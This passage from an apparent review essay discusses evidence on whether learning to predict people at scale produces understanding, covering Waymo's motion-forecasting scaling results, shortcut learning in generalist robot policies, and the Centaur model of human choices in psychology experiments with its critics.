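Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to situations that the model's own errors created and the recordings didn't cover. They also note that an earlier study found a similar plateau. But the test covered only two highways in one simulator, and a network trained on real images may drive badly there just because the images look different. A later paper, *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), incorrectly describes the study as finding steady gains in both prediction and closed-loop driving.

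The robotaxi company Waymo got a more encouraging result from a much larger dataset. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models learned to use the previous five seconds of movement to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, including Waymo's own car. As the researchers used more computing power, the loss fell steadily and closed-loop driving in a simulator improved.

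This is the best evidence here that predicting skilled people at scale produces a better driver, even though the models' input included a history. But that input was a prepared description of the scene, with the position and speed of each road user, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, so the models didn't have to find the causes in raw images. Engineers had already decided which parts of the world matter to a driver, and a network with this input couldn't make the dashboard mistake. Predicting everyone on the road may also have taught the models how other people react, which a model that predicts only its own car is less likely to learn.

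The content of the recordings matters as well as their length. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which adding recordings of rare situations helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. That fits the earlier results with stopped cars, since ordinary driving is mostly repetition. In NVIDIA's collection, 92 percent of the driving was lane keeping.

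### Robots that learn from many laboratories

Companies and universities train general-purpose robot models on demonstrations by human operators, who guide a robot's arm through tasks such as picking up a cup. No single laboratory can record enough demonstrations, so developers combine collections from many places.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) argues that this way of combining data encourages shortcuts, because each collection has little variety and differs a lot from the others. Suppose one laboratory records only cup-lifting on a white table, and another records only drawer-opening on a wooden one. The colour of the table then predicts the operator's actions as well as the instruction does, so a model could ignore the instruction without raising its loss. Adding ten times as many of the same recordings wouldn't change this, but adding a few recordings of each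 task on the other table would.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al., 2025) tested several robot models for this kind of weakness. Success rates on a standard set of simulated tasks dropped from 95 percent to below 30 percent after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting position for the robot. The models also tended to ignore changes to the wording of their instructions. A model that had learned why an operator reached for the cup would have acted differently when the instruction was to do something else.

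Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and found, as *DriveVLA-W0* reports, that robots generalised better as the number of different places and objects in their training data grew, with gains roughly following a power law. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place or with the same object made almost no difference. With varied enough data, which four people could collect in an afternoon, the robots succeeded about 90 percent of the time at two tasks in new places with new objects.

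These results conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so their models never had to work out from an instruction which task to perform. Varying the place and the objects broke the link between the task and its surroundings, which the mixed collections fail to do. Ninety percent success in a new kitchen shows that the robot isn't relying on the old kitchen's appearance, but not what it would do if the operator's purpose changed.

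### Predicting people in psychology experiments

Marcel Binz, Elif Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a model meant to predict human behaviour in general, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which included about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The participants were non-experts, mostly ordinary volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks such as choosing between slot machines, so Centaur learned to predict common habits and mistakes along with good decisions.

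On participants it hadn't encountered in training, Centaur's average loss was about 0.63 bits per choice. Psychologists' models, each designed for a particular kind of task, averaged 0.81 bits, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.84. Binz and colleagues also replaced an experiment's spaceship story with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had always had two, and tried logic problems unlike anything in the training records. Centaur still predicted people better than Llama did. Binz and colleagues write that it can predict and simulate people in "any experiment expressible in natural language".

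The spaceship experiment, known as the two-step task, was designed to separate two ways of making a decision. A participant chooses one of two ships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other ship's planet, and the participant may find treasure on either. Suppose a ship flies to the other ship's planet and the participant finds treasure there. A participant who repeats whatever choice led to treasure will pick the same ship again, while one who thinks about where the ships usually go will pick the other ship, because it is more likely to reach that planet. Real participants range from one extreme to the other.

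*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, accepts that the model reproduces this range when it simulates participants. Centaur's loss on real choices in the task is 0.51, compared with 0.69 for guessing between two options. The critique objects that no part of Centaur's design computes where a ship is likely to go.

That objection isn't decisive, because nothing in Othello-GPT's design represented a board either. But the behaviour is weak evidence too. To imitate a participant who thinks about the planets, a model needs only a four-entry table of the chances of choosing the same ship again after a usual or a rare trip, with or without treasure. The table doesn't represent the planets, yet it would predict the participant's choices quite well. It would fail if the experimenter announced that the ships had swapped routes.

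*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step toward a "model of behavior *sans* cognition". It argues that the same method would fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them, so a good fit isn't evidence of a theory of the mind. This is right about the method, but a network trained on human choices may still contain something that resembles the processes behind them. Finding out would require probes and edits like those for board games. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes a related point. In any experiment, Centaur reads the instructions and its earlier responses, then gives the next response. It therefore does memory tests and gambling tasks the same way, by continuing a text, although they make different demands on people.

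In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), two other critics, Wei Liu and Nai Ding, removed the instructions from some of the experiments given to Centaur, and in one version the task descriptions too. In another version, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur kept predicting the original participants' choices instead, in some tasks still better than the psychologists' models did. It was most accurate with the original instructions, so it made some use of them, but much of its accuracy evidently came from patterns in the choices themselves. People often repeat a choice or alternate between two, and a model can exploit that just as a driving model exploits the last action.

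The order to answer "J" is a less decisive test than it looks, because the text after it still contained the original participants' choices, many of which weren't "J". A good predictor would soon stop predicting that these people would follow the order. A fairer test would give new instructions to new participants and compare their choices with Centaur's predictions.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues came closer to this by giving Centaur tasks with well-known human limits. It could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven, and it reported reaction times of one millisecond when asked to respond quickly. Limited short-term memory helps cause what people do in many experiments. These results suggest that Centaur learned some effects of that limit where they appeared in its training records, without having anything like the limit itself.

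The Nature article partly answers the complaint about mechanisms, because it treats Centaur as a tool for finding theories and leaves a unified theory of the mind for later. In one example, participants chose between two products after reading the ratings of four reviewers, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek's R1 produced the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and use the most reliable reviewer to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not. In many of them, people had sided with a reliable reviewer against the majority. A revised formula that combined both considerations predicted participants' choices about as well as Centaur did.
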